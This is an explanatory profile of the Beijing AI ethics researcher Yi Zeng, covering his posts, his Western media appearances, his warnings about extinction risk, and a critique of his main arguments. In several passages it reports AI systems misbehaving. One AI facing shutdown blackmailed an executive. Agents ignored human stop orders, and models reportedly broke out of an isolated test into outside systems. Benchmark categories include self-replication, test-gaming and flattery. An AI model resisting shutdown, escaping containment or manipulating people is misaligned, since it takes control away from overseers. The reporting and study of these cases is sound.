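# Yi Zeng's major interviews and public profile in Western media

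## Who is Yi Zeng, and how did Western audiences come to know him?

Yi Zeng (曾毅, or Zeng Yi in Chinese order) is a Beijing computer scientist who works on brain-inspired AI and on the ethics, safety and governance of AI. For more than a decade he worked at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main state research organisation, and Chinese media now introduce him as a chair professor at Renmin University. Foreign audiences know him best for his warnings. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction, and in spring 2026 he joined, from China, a panel on AI risk that US Senator Bernie Sanders held on Capitol Hill. Few Chinese scientists speak as often to foreign audiences about the subject. (A different Yi Zeng, at Virginia Tech, publishes on attacks against language models. The two are easy to mix up.)

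### Brain-inspired AI

Zeng's earlier papers had little to do with the brain. Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, lists first-author papers from 2012 and 2013 on knowledge bases, which store facts as explicit links between named things. One presented CASIA-KB, a Chinese knowledge base that drew on structured and unstructured web material.

He then moved to brain-inspired AI, which copies structures or processes of biological brains. The usual example is a network of spiking neurons. A standard artificial neuron adds up its inputs with different weights and passes on one number. A spiking neuron keeps a running charge that slowly leaks away. Incoming pulses raise the charge, and when it crosses a threshold the neuron fires its own pulse and resets, so the timing of the pulses also carries information. LCFI's *Yi Zeng*, a profile at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence,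 names his main project as the Brain-inspired Cognitive Engine, a spiking architecture that he hopes will lead towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do about the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence, a term he uses in his warnings, means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

Some of the group's work directly compares machines with human perception. According to Baidu Baike, Zeng's team found a way in 2023 to convert standard image datasets into illusory contours, edges that people see where none are drawn, and used the converted images to measure how well deep learning models detect these contours.

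The field also has a strategic side. *China AI Brain Research*, from CSET, a Georgetown University think tank on security and technology, treats brain-inspired AI as one of three strands of a Chinese research initiative, alongside brain mapping and brain-computer interfaces. CSET judged the initiative genuine and counted national commitment among China's advantages. Zeng's long-term goal, according to Business Chief's *These are the five most influential people in AI in Asia* (2023), is a working model of cognition that could serve as the "brain" of future intelligent machines. He is therefore warning about advanced AI while trying to build AGI himself.

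### His posts, and who gave them to him

Zeng holds or has held well over a dozen titles, and Western biographies tend to list them together in a single paragraph, though they carry very different weight. Some come from the Chinese state, some from international organisations and some from institutes that he founded. A listener may take him for a government voice, a UN expert or an independent scientist, depending on which titles the host reads out.

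His main state post is a seat on the national committee for the governance of "new generation" AI, an advisory body under the Ministry of Science and Technology. Baidu Baike dates his membership from 15 February 2019. English biographies call him a "board member", while the Chinese entry calls him a 委员, an ordinary committee member, which sounds less senior. *Professor Yi Zeng*, a page from the British responsible AI research programme RAI UK, also lists a seat on the AI ethics sub-committee of China's national science and technology ethics committee. These seats give him a way to influence policy without making him an official, and RAI UK's list of his posts, which is the fullest, includes no job in a ministry.

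Some biographies make the state connection clearer than others. The Berggruen Institute's *Yi Zeng*, which dates from his fellowship at the American-based institute's China center between 2018 and 2020, names the ministry in its first sentence. UNIDIR's *Yi Zeng* and RAI UK omit the ministry and place the committee simply "in China", so a reader of either page could easily miss that the committee belongs to a government department.

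Zeng's international posts began a year after his national one. He joined UNESCO's expert group on AI ethics (on 15 March 2020, according to Baidu Baike) and helped develop the organisation's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. The World Health Organization put him on its expert group on AI in health. In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced an advisory body on the international governance of AI, with Zeng as a member. Zeng is also a non-resident senior fellow at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. HCSS, a security think tank in The Hague, lists him in *GC REAIM Commissioner* as a commissioner of an international commission on responsible military AI. All of these bodies study issues and make recommendations, but they cannot bind governments.

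Zeng's post at the World Internet Conference fits neither group well, because the conference is an international organisation in form but has Chinese government backing and holds its yearly summit in Wuzhen, in eastern China. RAI UK lists him as co-chair of the conference's AI committee, and Chinese media now call him the chair.

Zeng also founded several organisations, including the Center for Long-term AI, a cooperation network on AI for the UN's development goals, and another network on defence AI and arms control. BrainCog's *Yi Zeng*, his own laboratory's page, adds the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which is part of the Institute of Automation. SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025), a participant page from the Singapore Conference on AI, lists him as founding director of a Beijing laboratory for "safe AI and superalignment". Superalignment is research on keeping AI that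 surpasses people in line with what people want. These titles are good evidence of what Zeng wants to work on but weaker evidence of his official standing, since founders largely define their own roles.

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) is easy to confuse with Britain's AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, because their short names are similar. SCAI and RAI UK both call Zeng the Beijing institute's founding dean, while the Paris Peace Forum's *Zeng Yi* calls him "founding director". These titles don't show who chartered or funds the institute, and neither SCAI nor RAI UK mentions a government department behind it or any power to license, inspect or block an AI system. It is safest to think of it as a research institute that exerts influence by giving advice.

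In a November 2026 interview for Guangming Online, the website of a Communist Party newspaper, Zeng asked whether the government could become the body that alerts companies to safety hazards in good time (Xing [邢], 2026, *乌镇声音｜曾毅：“安全这件事，鱼与熊掌可以兼得”*). This also suggests that his own institute did not have that authority, since he would otherwise have had little reason to ask.

The same interview introduced him as Wu Yuzhang Chair Professor at Renmin University's Gaoling School of AI and did not mention the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The change seems to be recent. Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* (2025), a report on a lecture he gave at Peking University, still placed him at the Institute of Automation on 5 November 2025. By 4 July 2026, Guancha (观察者网) described him in *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) as both the Renmin chair and dean of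 Beijing-AISI. He took up the chair, or at least began using the title, in the eight months between. It is less clear whether he has given up his Academy post, which RAI UK's undated page still lists. Western introductions that call him a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences may well be out of date.

### The TIME100 AI profile

Many Western readers first encountered Zeng on 7 September 2023, when TIME published its first list of the 100 most influential people in AI. *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* (Jacobs, 2023) describes how TIME's editors and reporters spent months collecting recommendations from dozens of sources, narrowed hundreds of nominations to 100, and interviewed nearly everyone on the final list. They used no formula or score. Naina Bajekal, the editor in charge, said that besides industry leaders the magazine wanted people outside the companies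 "who are grappling with profound ethical questions", a description that suits Zeng. The list therefore reflects an editorial judgement about prominence and does not measure how much Zeng influenced any particular policy.

TIME divided its 2023 list of 100 AI leaders into leaders, innovators, shapers and thinkers, according to U of T Department of Computer Science's *U of T CS faculty and alumni among Time magazine’s TIME100* (2023). 21CTO's *Who Are the 100 Most Influential AI Leaders of 2023* (2023) places Zeng among the thinkers, alongside Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Fei-Fei Li, Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell. That page is a condensed republication on a developers' website, so Zeng's grouping is probable rather than certain.

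Business Chief, a trade publication that picked out five Asian names from the list, quoted Zeng's statement in the TIME profile that he was "highly involved in policymaking through national governance committees". He had by then sat on the science ministry's committee for four and a half years, which supports his claim to have had access. But this is his own account of his role, and in the quoted words he doesn't name any rule or draft that he changed. The statement also fits slightly awkwardly with the "thinkers" label, because TIME seems to have grouped him with the scientists and philosophers, while he drew attention to his work with the state.

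The two summaries are otherwise largely similar. Both begin with his research on brain-inspired AI and then cover his work on ethics. Business Chief mentions his part in the Beijing AI Principles (a 2019 Chinese statement on how AI should be researched, used and governed) and the UNESCO recommendation, while 21CTO mentions the WHO's guidance on AI in health. Neither mentions extinction risk, although he had raised it at the Security Council seven weeks earlier. Readers who learned about Zeng from this coverage would have seen him mainly as an ethicist who also ran a laboratory. Business Chief's other four choices were the head of Baidu, the investor Kai-Fu Lee, a Microsoft researcher and Taiwan's digital minister. Zeng was the only professor among the five and the only one whose main job was at a Chinese state institution.

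### Where he has appeared

Specialists had noticed him earlier. His Berggruen fellowship began in 2018, with the stated purpose of mapping the AI principles published by governments, companies and other groups around the world. His team drafted Beijing's principles at about the same time, and *MIT Technology Review* covered them within a week of their release in May 2019. Academic invitations followed. Carnegie Council's *Yi Zeng*, from an ethics institute in New York, lists him as co-director of a China-UK centre on AI ethics, and CAIML's *Yi Zeng* is a speaker page from a lecture series at the Technical University of Vienna.

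UNIDIR, HCSS and the Paris Peace Forum carry almost the same paragraph about Zeng, with the same posts in nearly the same order, which suggests that he or his office supplied the text. Such pages show that many institutions wanted him on a programme, but they provide very little independent evidence of his influence.

The table gives his main dated appearances and one published statement, and marks what kind of host each had.

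| Date | Host or outlet | Kind of host | Format | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2019 | Drafting team led by Zeng, Beijing | Chinese research initiative | Published statement | The Beijing AI Principles |
| 18 July 2023 | UN Security Council | International body | Briefing | AI, peace and security |
| 7 September 2023 | TIME | Western outlet, in English | Profile with interview | His research, ethics work and role in policymaking |
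| 26 April 2025 | Singapore Conference on AI | Conference in Asia, outside China | Participant | AI safety |
| 5 November 2025 | Yenching Academy, Peking University | Chinese university | Lecture and interview | Global governance of AI for sustainable development |
| Spring 2026 | Senator Bernie Sanders, Capitol Hill | Western politician, in English | Panel, joined from China | AI risk |
| 4 July 2026 | World Peace Forum, Beijing | Chinese forum | Discussion | Control of AI, extinction risk, effects on human thinking |
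| 5 November 2026 | Guangming Online, Wuzhen | Chinese state media, in Chinese | Interview | Safety and development |

TIME is the only Western news outlet among these appearances. The Sanders panel reached an American audience, but a politician organized it and Zeng was one of several speakers. CGTN, the international arm of China's state broadcaster, has interviewed him in English more than once. Judging by these appearances, Zeng answers questions in English more often on Chinese state television than in the Western press. His formal appearances at the Security Council and on Capitol Hill, however, were more prestigious than any of his appearances on CGTN.

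Western audiences have mostly come to know Zeng through formats where he could choose what to say, which matters for how much weight to put on his words. An interviewer at a state broadcaster is unlikely to press him on Chinese policy, a short magazine profile has no room to, and a UN briefing involves no cross-examination.

However, Zeng does not seem to reserve his warnings about extinction for foreign audiences. At the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2026, which the Chinese press covered, he said that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI and that the risk of AI replacing humanity and causing its extinction had always existed. Guancha's second report from the session, *曾毅：生成式AI让人类的大脑越来越扁平* (2026), led with his more everyday complaint that generative AI is making human brains "flatter".

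## How did his message change after ChatGPT?

Zeng was writing about the risks of superintelligence three and a half years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023 he mostly put new emphasis on this old worry, but he also warned that AI could cause human extinction well before anyone builds a superintelligence, a claim absent from his main statements of 2019 and 2020.

### What he said in 2019 and 2020

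The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, published on 25 May 2019 with Zeng as lead drafter, contains seven principles on research and development, three on use and five on governance. Most resemble those in Western codes from the same years. Under them, developers should respect privacy and autonomy, reduce bias and make their systems easier to explain, and users should understand how a system may affect their rights. One governance principle calls for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race".

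The fifteenth and last principle, "Long-term Planning", encourages continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence, along with "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial in the future. So Zeng was aware of the subject before 2023. But the wording is mild, with no mention of catastrophe or extinction, and it imposes no obligations.

The mild wording may reflect the kind of document more than Zeng's views. Leading universities, institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance all endorsed the principles on the day of release. *Why does Beijing suddenly care about AI ethics?* (2019), a note by the law firm CMS, names Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent among the alliance's members. A text that has to suit all of them will probably be milder than its lead drafter's own views, so the 2019 wording is best read as a lower bound on Zeng's concern.

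Zeng presented the principles as an invitation to other countries to cooperate. In Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), he called AI "a common challenge for all humanity" and said only global coordination could make it good for people and nature.

Foreign readers were more interested in the Chinese state. *Media coverage*, a list that Zeng's ethics centre keeps, dates *MIT Technology Review*'s report, "Why does Beijing suddenly care about AI ethics?", to 31 May 2019. Its opening paragraphs, which EISMD reprinted, treated the principles as a possible sign that Beijing would rethink how it uses AI. They mentioned criticism of China for monitoring its citizens, quoted the line on privacy and freedom, and described the code as remarkably similar to Western ones. They did not mention superintelligence. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019),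 a commentary published the next month, did mention the last principle. It said the Beijing text had more substance than the OECD's recent principles and noted that the text "even acknowledges" the risks of AGI and superintelligence.

Zeng was more direct in April 2020, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked several researchers about the pandemic. Gronlund (2020) published his answers in *Yi Zeng*. Asked what Covid-19 could teach about other catastrophic risks, such as nuclear war and AI, Zeng replied that the world had lacked strategic design and long-term research, and that the same lesson applied to AI. He said nobody knew when AGI or superintelligence would arrive, but whichever way people built them "there could be various different potential catastrophic risks". He wanted a well-coordinated global team to work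 on the problem. The phrase "strategic design" also appears in the fifteenth principle, but the 2019 wording was only "potential risks".

He also discussed surveillance, the subject that had interested *MIT Technology Review*. He said some of the health surveillance systems built for the pandemic might stay in place, but not so many that they harmed privacy and human rights.

That same spring, *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) examined why Europe and North America find it hard to work with East Asia on AI. It argued that mistrust between the regions owes more to misunderstanding, and less to real disagreement, than people often suppose, and that countries can sometimes agree on practical matters while disagreeing about values. In a summary at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk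 (CSER), the authors warned that talk of an AI race between superpowers threatens cooperation, and that competition may lead countries to underinvest in safety. Zeng was the fourth of five authors, so the paper is weaker evidence of his own thinking than an interview. Gabbott, in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, called it "fairly remarkable" and said that it had received surprisingly little attention outside academia.

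### The open letters of spring 2023

Zeng's name was on two open letters with different demands in spring 2023. The first, in March, was the Future of Life Institute's call for AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence, lists him among the letter's signatories.

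The second was the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023. The one-sentence statement puts reducing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. According to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk, backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023), more than 370 experts and industry figures signed, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other two signatories from China were Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan, both of Tsinghua University.

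The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war was close to the one the Future of Life Institute had put to Zeng in 2020. The word "extinction" was a bigger change, because a catastrophe can leave survivors. Zeng's signature on a one-sentence statement revealed little about why he believed it, but he gave his reasons seven weeks later.

### The Security Council briefing

Britain convened the UN Security Council's first debate on AI on 18 July 2023, with two outside briefers. According to the verbatim record, *9381st meeting* (2023), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke first and urged governments to develop ways of testing AI systems. Zeng spoke next and began by saying he was giving his "personal view".

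He started with the benefits of AI. He said most work on AI for the UN's development goals went into education and health care, and very little into biodiversity, climate or peace. He wanted countries to use AI to detect disinformation and to defend networks instead of attacking them.

Zeng's warnings began with existing AI. He said that current systems, including generative ones, process information and seem intelligent but "have no real understanding", so nobody should trust them as responsible agents in making decisions. He therefore concluded that AI should not directly make life-and-death decisions or automate diplomacy, especially negotiations between countries, where it could exploit and amplify human weaknesses such as deception and distrust. He also concluded that people must have real control over every AI-enabled weapon, which means that human operators must not face more information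 than they can handle.

The clearest sign of ChatGPT's influence on the briefing is his objection, in the same passage, to chatbots that write "I think" and "I suggest" when there is no "I" in the model.

Zeng then warned that both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of human extinction. In the near term, he said, people have found no way to protect themselves from AI that exploits their weaknesses, and such a system would not know what humans, life or death are. In the long term, nobody has given superintelligence a practical reason to protect humankind, and finding one may take decades. He thought that people might first have to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment. He did not explain how AI that exploits human weaknesses would cause extinction.

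His proposals were modest by comparison. He said that humans should always make, and be responsible for, the final decision on using nuclear weapons. He suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI for peace and security, because experts would find it easier to reach a consensus, and he wanted the UN to play the central role in setting up a global framework. He did not ask anyone to slow down or stop AI development, even though he had apparently signed the pause letter four months earlier.

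The briefing circulates in two versions, the UN record and Zeng's own text, *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), which also ran in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* the day after the briefing. Zeng's text refers to AI "replacing and causing the extinction of humankind", while the UN record has only "causing human extinction". A UN press summary is closer to the record, so he probably used the record's wording when he spoke. The published text also lacks his opening remark about a personal view, so *Global Times* readers did not see the clearest sign that he was not speaking for China.

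China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, did speak for China later in the same meeting. The table compares the two men's statements on the points where Zeng's briefing was most specific.

| Topic | Zeng | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction and superintelligence | Warned of both | Mentioned neither, but wanted to prevent "risks beyond human control" |
| Nuclear weapons | Humans always keep the final decision | No mention |
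| Autonomous weapons | AI must not directly make life-and-death decisions | "Autonomous machine killing" must not occur |
| Stopping AI | No proposal | Humankind needs the ability to press a "pause button" |
| The UN | Central role, and a Security Council working group | "Central coordinating role", and Council studies of AI in conflict |
| Other countries | No criticism | Some developed countries seek "technological hegemony" and obstruct others |

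Zeng and Zhang agreed on a good deal, and some of their language overlaps. Zeng ended with "a shared future for all", which is close to the official Chinese phrase that Zhang used, "a community of a shared future for humankind". But nothing in Zhang's statement matches the two gravest parts of Zeng's. On nuclear weapons, Zeng was closer to Secretary-General Guterres, who had told the same meeting that human control over them should never be withdrawn. According to MIRI, Xi Jinping publicly agreed with Joe Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Zeng had taken this position at the Council 16 months earlier, though nothing suggests that he caused the agreement.

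Some other delegations took up his themes. Switzerland quoted his line that AI should "never, ever pretend to be human". Mozambique favoured a treaty if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged. Brazil was warier of treating AI mainly as a security matter and thought the General Assembly was a better place for a long-term discussion, which is a reason to doubt Zeng's idea of a Security Council working group.

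English-language coverage of the meeting emphasized different points. South China Morning Post's *China says AI should not become 'runaway horse'* led with the ambassador's comparison of AI to a bolting horse and an American warning about censorship. Philippine News Agency's *UN holds first-ever talks on artificial intelligence* quoted Zeng, under the heading "Human control", on what AI should never do. The UN's summary selected his points about understanding and extinction. In *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023*, a note for the Millennium Project, a futures think tank, Glenn (2023) reported that Zeng wanted near-term and long-term strategies against "human extinction from superintelligence". That wording is imprecise, because Zeng had said that part of the risk came from AI far short of superintelligence, and this was the newest part of his message.

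### From warning to asking for a halt

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported a new Future of Life Institute statement on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Hardin (2026) gives the full text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. By the institute's count, the statement later reached 134,015 signatures.

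The statement covers only superintelligence, which the institute defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, and not today's tools. It sets no end date, unlike the six-month pause proposed in 2023. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" and amounted to a demand for adequate safety measures.

Zeng signed and published a comment online. He repeated its substance at the Sanders panel on the evening of 29 April 2026 in Washington (the morning of 30 April in Beijing). The transcript is in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. He said there was still no scientific evidence and no "practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough", and that the world was not ready to welcome superintelligence as something other than a controllable tool. His point about evidence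 and safety fits the condition about scientific consensus. His point about the world's readiness relates more loosely to the condition about public support.

The request for a halt follows fairly naturally from what Zeng told the Security Council in 2023, that it may take decades to find a reason for superintelligence to protect people. The institute says leading experts believe superintelligence could arrive in less than ten years. If both claims are right, somebody has to delay it, though Zeng did not draw that conclusion at the Council. He has not turned against advanced AI in general. "I'm not saying we shouldn't have powerful AI," he told the Sanders panel.

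He made the case for delay in China too. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) excerpted an interview with *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, in which he said that it was better "to slow down a bit" and build a foundation for safety. He also supported an international institution for AI and praised the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative. The fuller Chinese version, Peng [彭] (2026), in *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, describes the statement as a call to 暂缓, or put off, research on superintelligence, which is softer than "prohibition". Still, the Party's newspaper let Zeng explain why people had signed it.

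By the time of the Sanders panel he was impatient with declarations. He recalled his briefing of three years earlier and said that keeping AI away from nuclear weapons was now a world consensus. "What we need is no longer only consensus," he said, and asked for concrete actions that were technically feasible and acceptable to societies. He based this call for action on Wang Yangming, a Ming-dynasty philosopher who taught that knowing and acting belong together. His goal had changed since 2023, when he recommended a working group partly because it could reach a consensus more easily.

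But he did not say what the actions should be. The most specific measure he mentioned was a set of rules from ten Chinese ministries that limits how human-like AI services may interact with children, which has little to do with superintelligence. He came closer to a workable proposal in his Guangming Online interview, when he asked whether the government could alert companies to safety hazards. But that idea concerns warnings inside China, and would not give two rival countries a way to check that neither was building a superintelligence.

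### Which themes were new?

Since 2019, Zeng has consistently supported international cooperation and disliked the idea of an AI race. His concern about superintelligence is just as old, but it became much more severe. He warned of "potential risks" in 2019 and "catastrophic" ones in 2020, both before ChatGPT, and of extinction in 2023. He also separated near-term from long-term problems before ChatGPT, since *Media coverage* lists a talk he gave in April 2021 on "Near-term and Long-term Challenges for Creating Ethical AI".

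The symbiotic society was also part of Zeng's message from the start. The Beijing AI Principles mention a philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis", and Zeng told Nesta, a British innovation foundation, that this came from the Chinese idea of harmony, in which all forms of life evolve together instead of competing. He used the phrase in the title of his November 2020 slides for a European forum of ethics councils, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, 2020). Over time, he asked more of people. In 2019 he presented symbiosis mainly as a spirit in which to cooperate on governance. By the Security Council briefing, he was saying that people might have to change how they treat other species, and in later slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he called aligning humans with the future "even harder" than aligning AI with humans.

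That leaves four themes that first appear in 2023 or later: extinction as a risk of present-day AI, the complaint about chatbots that pose as people, the rule on nuclear weapons, and the calls to pause or prohibit development. ChatGPT probably explains the complaint about chatbots, but it is harder to credit with the others. The Security Council had asked about peace and security, a subject that naturally includes nuclear weapons, and hundreds of other researchers began to speak publicly of extinction in the same months. Some of the change in tone may simply reflect that Zeng was speaking for himself by then, while in 2019 he had been drafting for a committee.

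## What does he keep arguing, and do the arguments hold?

Zeng repeats five arguments in his interviews and talks from 2024 to 2026. He made four of them at the Sanders panel, and he stated the fifth, that safety need not make AI less capable, most plainly in Wuzhen in November 2026. His practical advice mostly holds up against the objections, but some of the reasoning behind it doesn't.

### Current AI has no real understanding

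Zeng told the Sanders panel that AI could bring catastrophe without superintelligence, because people misunderstand the AI they already have. As at the Security Council, he said that AI processes information without real understanding. He added that it is powerful but does not know what people mean by love, and that companies want the public to believe otherwise. In Pekingnology's transcript, he also recalls a journalist who replied "I just don't believe you" when he explained that AI has no emotions.

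He says similar things about art and science. In his Yenching Academy interview, he said AI paintings and music are combinations of statistical patterns, with no insight into life. According to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), he told a symposium that AI still makes many mistakes that people don't, and that AI of real scientific significance may be quite far off.

His argument contains two claims. The first is that a system without understanding should fail at work that requires it. The second, about feeling and moral sense, is that a system may do the work without caring about anyone.

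The claim about ability looked weaker by late 2026. In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an automated research system look for better ways to train models for safety. It attacked a model, tried training recipes in small experiments and refined the best ones at full scale, which is a fair part of a junior scientist's work. Zhao, Liu and Kong (2026) reported in *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”* that in July two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such systems may still lack understanding in some sense, but that no longer helps much in predicting which intellectual tasks they will fail at.

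None of this settles Zeng's claim that AI has no feelings. Skill at running experiments is no evidence of compassion, and fluent talk about love is only weak evidence, because the training data contain so much of it. But Zeng has no test for feelings either, and infers that AI lacks them from the kind of system it is.

The bigger problem is that the danger doesn't seem to depend on understanding. Zeng's own institute tested whether AI agents obey a human who tells them to stop. GPT-5.2 failed in 100% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2%. By Zeng's account neither model understands anything, so a lack of understanding can't explain the difference. People can also underestimate a system because they think it "only" processes information, which is the opposite of the mistake he warns about. Zeng partly allows for this when he calls AI powerful, and he told the panel that it now works too fast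 for people to spot some risks in time.

His most dramatic example should be treated with caution. He told the Yenching audience of a "true case" in which a military AI, ordered to eliminate targets at all costs, classed an officer who tried to stop it as an obstruction and tried to attack the officer. He gave no date, place or name. The story closely resembles one that Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told in 2023 and soon corrected, saying he had described a thought experiment.

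### AI is a mirror of human society

Zeng argues that AI can deceive and manipulate without understanding anything because it copies people. At the Sanders panel, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark described an experiment in which an AI facing shutdown found out about an executive's affair and tried to blackmail him. Zeng answered that such behaviour does not really come from AI. "AI is a mirror," he said. His institute had found 94 classes of AI safety threat, each with a counterpart in human society.

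The 94 classes come from *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), on which Zeng is the last author. The team reviewed existing safety tests and research and sorted the risks into a hierarchy. Where no suitable test existed, senior researchers wrote sample cases based on laws, industry standards, game theory and social psychology. A language model then produced variations, and people checked them. The team also adapted ordinary exams. To test for flattery, it added a user's wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and recorded whether the model agreed with it. It ran the tests on 22 models and mostly used another model, GPT-4o, to judge the answers.

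The counts below are the paper's. The matches with human conduct are a rough outside judgement.

| Part of the benchmark | Classes | Easy to match with human conduct | Harder to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 30 (six areas of five) | Harassment, financial crime | None obvious |
| Agents acting on their own | 5 | Gaming a test | Errors on inputs unlike the training data |
| Robots, science, social behaviour, environment, catastrophe | 35 (five areas of seven) | Flattery, bluffing | Self-replication, AI's own use of energy and water |
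| Use in particular industries | 24 (eight sectors of three) | Discriminatory hiring | None obvious |

The number 94 reflects how the researchers chose to divide the subject, and another team could reasonably have arrived at 60 or 150. The paper's methods section doesn't describe any matching of the classes with human behaviour. Most of the classes have an obvious human counterpart, but "every" is hard to defend. A program that copies itself onto other computers resembles nothing a person can do, except under analogies so loose that almost anything would count as a match.

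A match also doesn't show that the AI learned the behaviour from people. People and AI may both cheat because cheating works. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told the same panel that a system with the wrong goal would resist being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal afterwards. That reasoning doesn't depend on a human example, and a game-playing program can exploit a flaw in the scoring without having read about human fraud. Zeng's own slides for "From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI" list AI that evolves to change its own goals, which is hard to describe as a reflection of human behaviour.

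In July 2026, according to Zhao and colleagues, Zeng said that his team had listed 176 negative patterns of human behaviour and that current large models showed fewer than 30 of them. That is at most about 17%. His prediction at the Sanders panel that AI could come to use 100% of such behaviours is now somewhat easier to test, since one can track whether the number rises. But he did not explain how the 176 patterns relate to the 94 classes.

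The mirror argument is a useful warning about training data, but it also favours his own field, brain-inspired AI. In the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *What Lies Ahead As We Embrace AI?* (2024), the text of a CGTN interview, he contrasted that approach with generative AI, which relies heavily on human data. If much of the trouble comes from the goals that training rewards, neither cleaner data nor a more brain-like design would remove it.

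### Gödel, Turing and "100% safe" AI

Zeng's third argument is mathematical. He told the Sanders panel that "maybe we cannot create a 100% safe AI", and then called this a scientific fact. He cited the programme of the mathematician David Hilbert, who in the 1920s sought a foundation for mathematics that was complete (every true statement has a proof), consistent (no contradictions) and decidable (a mechanical procedure can settle any statement). Zeng said that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing showed that these properties do not hold, so mathematically provable safety may be impossible.

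The history needs a small correction. Gödel showed that any consistent system strong enough for basic arithmetic, with axioms a machine could list, leaves some statements undecided and cannot prove its own consistency. He did not show that mathematics is inconsistent. Turing's result is more relevant to AI. He proved that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

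Turing's proof that no program can decide whether every program stops also rules out a perfect safety checker. Suppose a program is unsafe if it ever prints LAUNCH, and a checker correctly sorts all programs into safe and unsafe. For any program P, we can build a program Q that runs P with its output hidden and then prints LAUNCH. Q is unsafe exactly when P stops, so the checker could decide whether any program stops. Since Turing proved that impossible, the checker cannot exist. The same argument works for almost any other property of what programs do.

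But this only rules out a procedure that judges *every* program. It doesn't stop anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. Here is a program that sets the dose on a medical pump, where any dose from 0 to 10 is acceptable:

```
read a number x
if x > 10, set x to 10
if x < 0, set x to 0
output x
```

If x starts above 10, the program outputs 10. If it starts below 0, the program outputs 0. Otherwise x is between 0 and 10 and does not change. Those are all the cases, so the program never gives an unacceptable dose, whatever number it reads. Gödel's and Turing's results don't rule out this proof. Engineers can also use only programs that have such a proof, and then they don't need a universal checker.

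A language model with fixed weights and a maximum input length is in one way easier than Turing's case, because it has only finitely many possible inputs. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces and inputs of 1,000 pieces, there are 10^5000 of them. Nobody can check them one by one, and nobody knows a short argument that would cover them all for a large model. The difficulty comes from scale and missing methods, and has little to do with undecidability.

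Even with unlimited computing power, a proof would also need a precise definition of safe behavior. For the pump, "between 0 and 10" is enough, but there is no comparable formula for "does not manipulate people" or "does not help anyone build a weapon". The same paragraph of chemistry may teach one reader and help another make a weapon. *ForesightSafety Bench* uses GPT-4o as a judge, with different instructions for each kind of risk. This is a sensible way to run a test, but another model's opinion is not a definition that a mathematical proof can use.

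Zeng's conclusion is therefore more or less right, but for the wrong reason. In practice he wants to "maximize the level of safety" before building more powerful systems, a goal that doesn't depend on Gödel. In a short CGTN clip he gives a plainer reason for doing the work early, which is that a new algorithm on the web can have millions of users within ten minutes, and the risks come just as quickly. If certainty is impossible, somebody has to choose a level of risk low enough to proceed, and he has not proposed one.

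### Tools, partners, enemies and ants

Zeng often says that AI could be a tool, a "quasi-member" of society or an enemy (CGTN, 2024). He expects AI to remain a tool in the short term and thinks it could become a quasi-member later, citing Japanese guidelines from 2017 that already allow for this. One of his slides seems to link the role of competitor or enemy to "Most Countries in Western Society", with no evidence for this broad generalisation.

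His best-known argument about the third role uses ants. Sanders read it aloud: a future superintelligence may see people as people see ants today, and if people can't be kind to other forms of life, why should it be kind to people? In his Yenching lecture, Zeng said that a generative model asked about ants tends to list their uses, as medicine, animal feed or an ingredient in jam. He asked the audience whether they had ever thought of protecting ants, given how much power people have over them.

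Zeng argues that people should become kinder to other species and build altruistic AI. The result would be a symbiotic society in which humans, AI, animals and other living beings live together, and people may no longer rank above the others.

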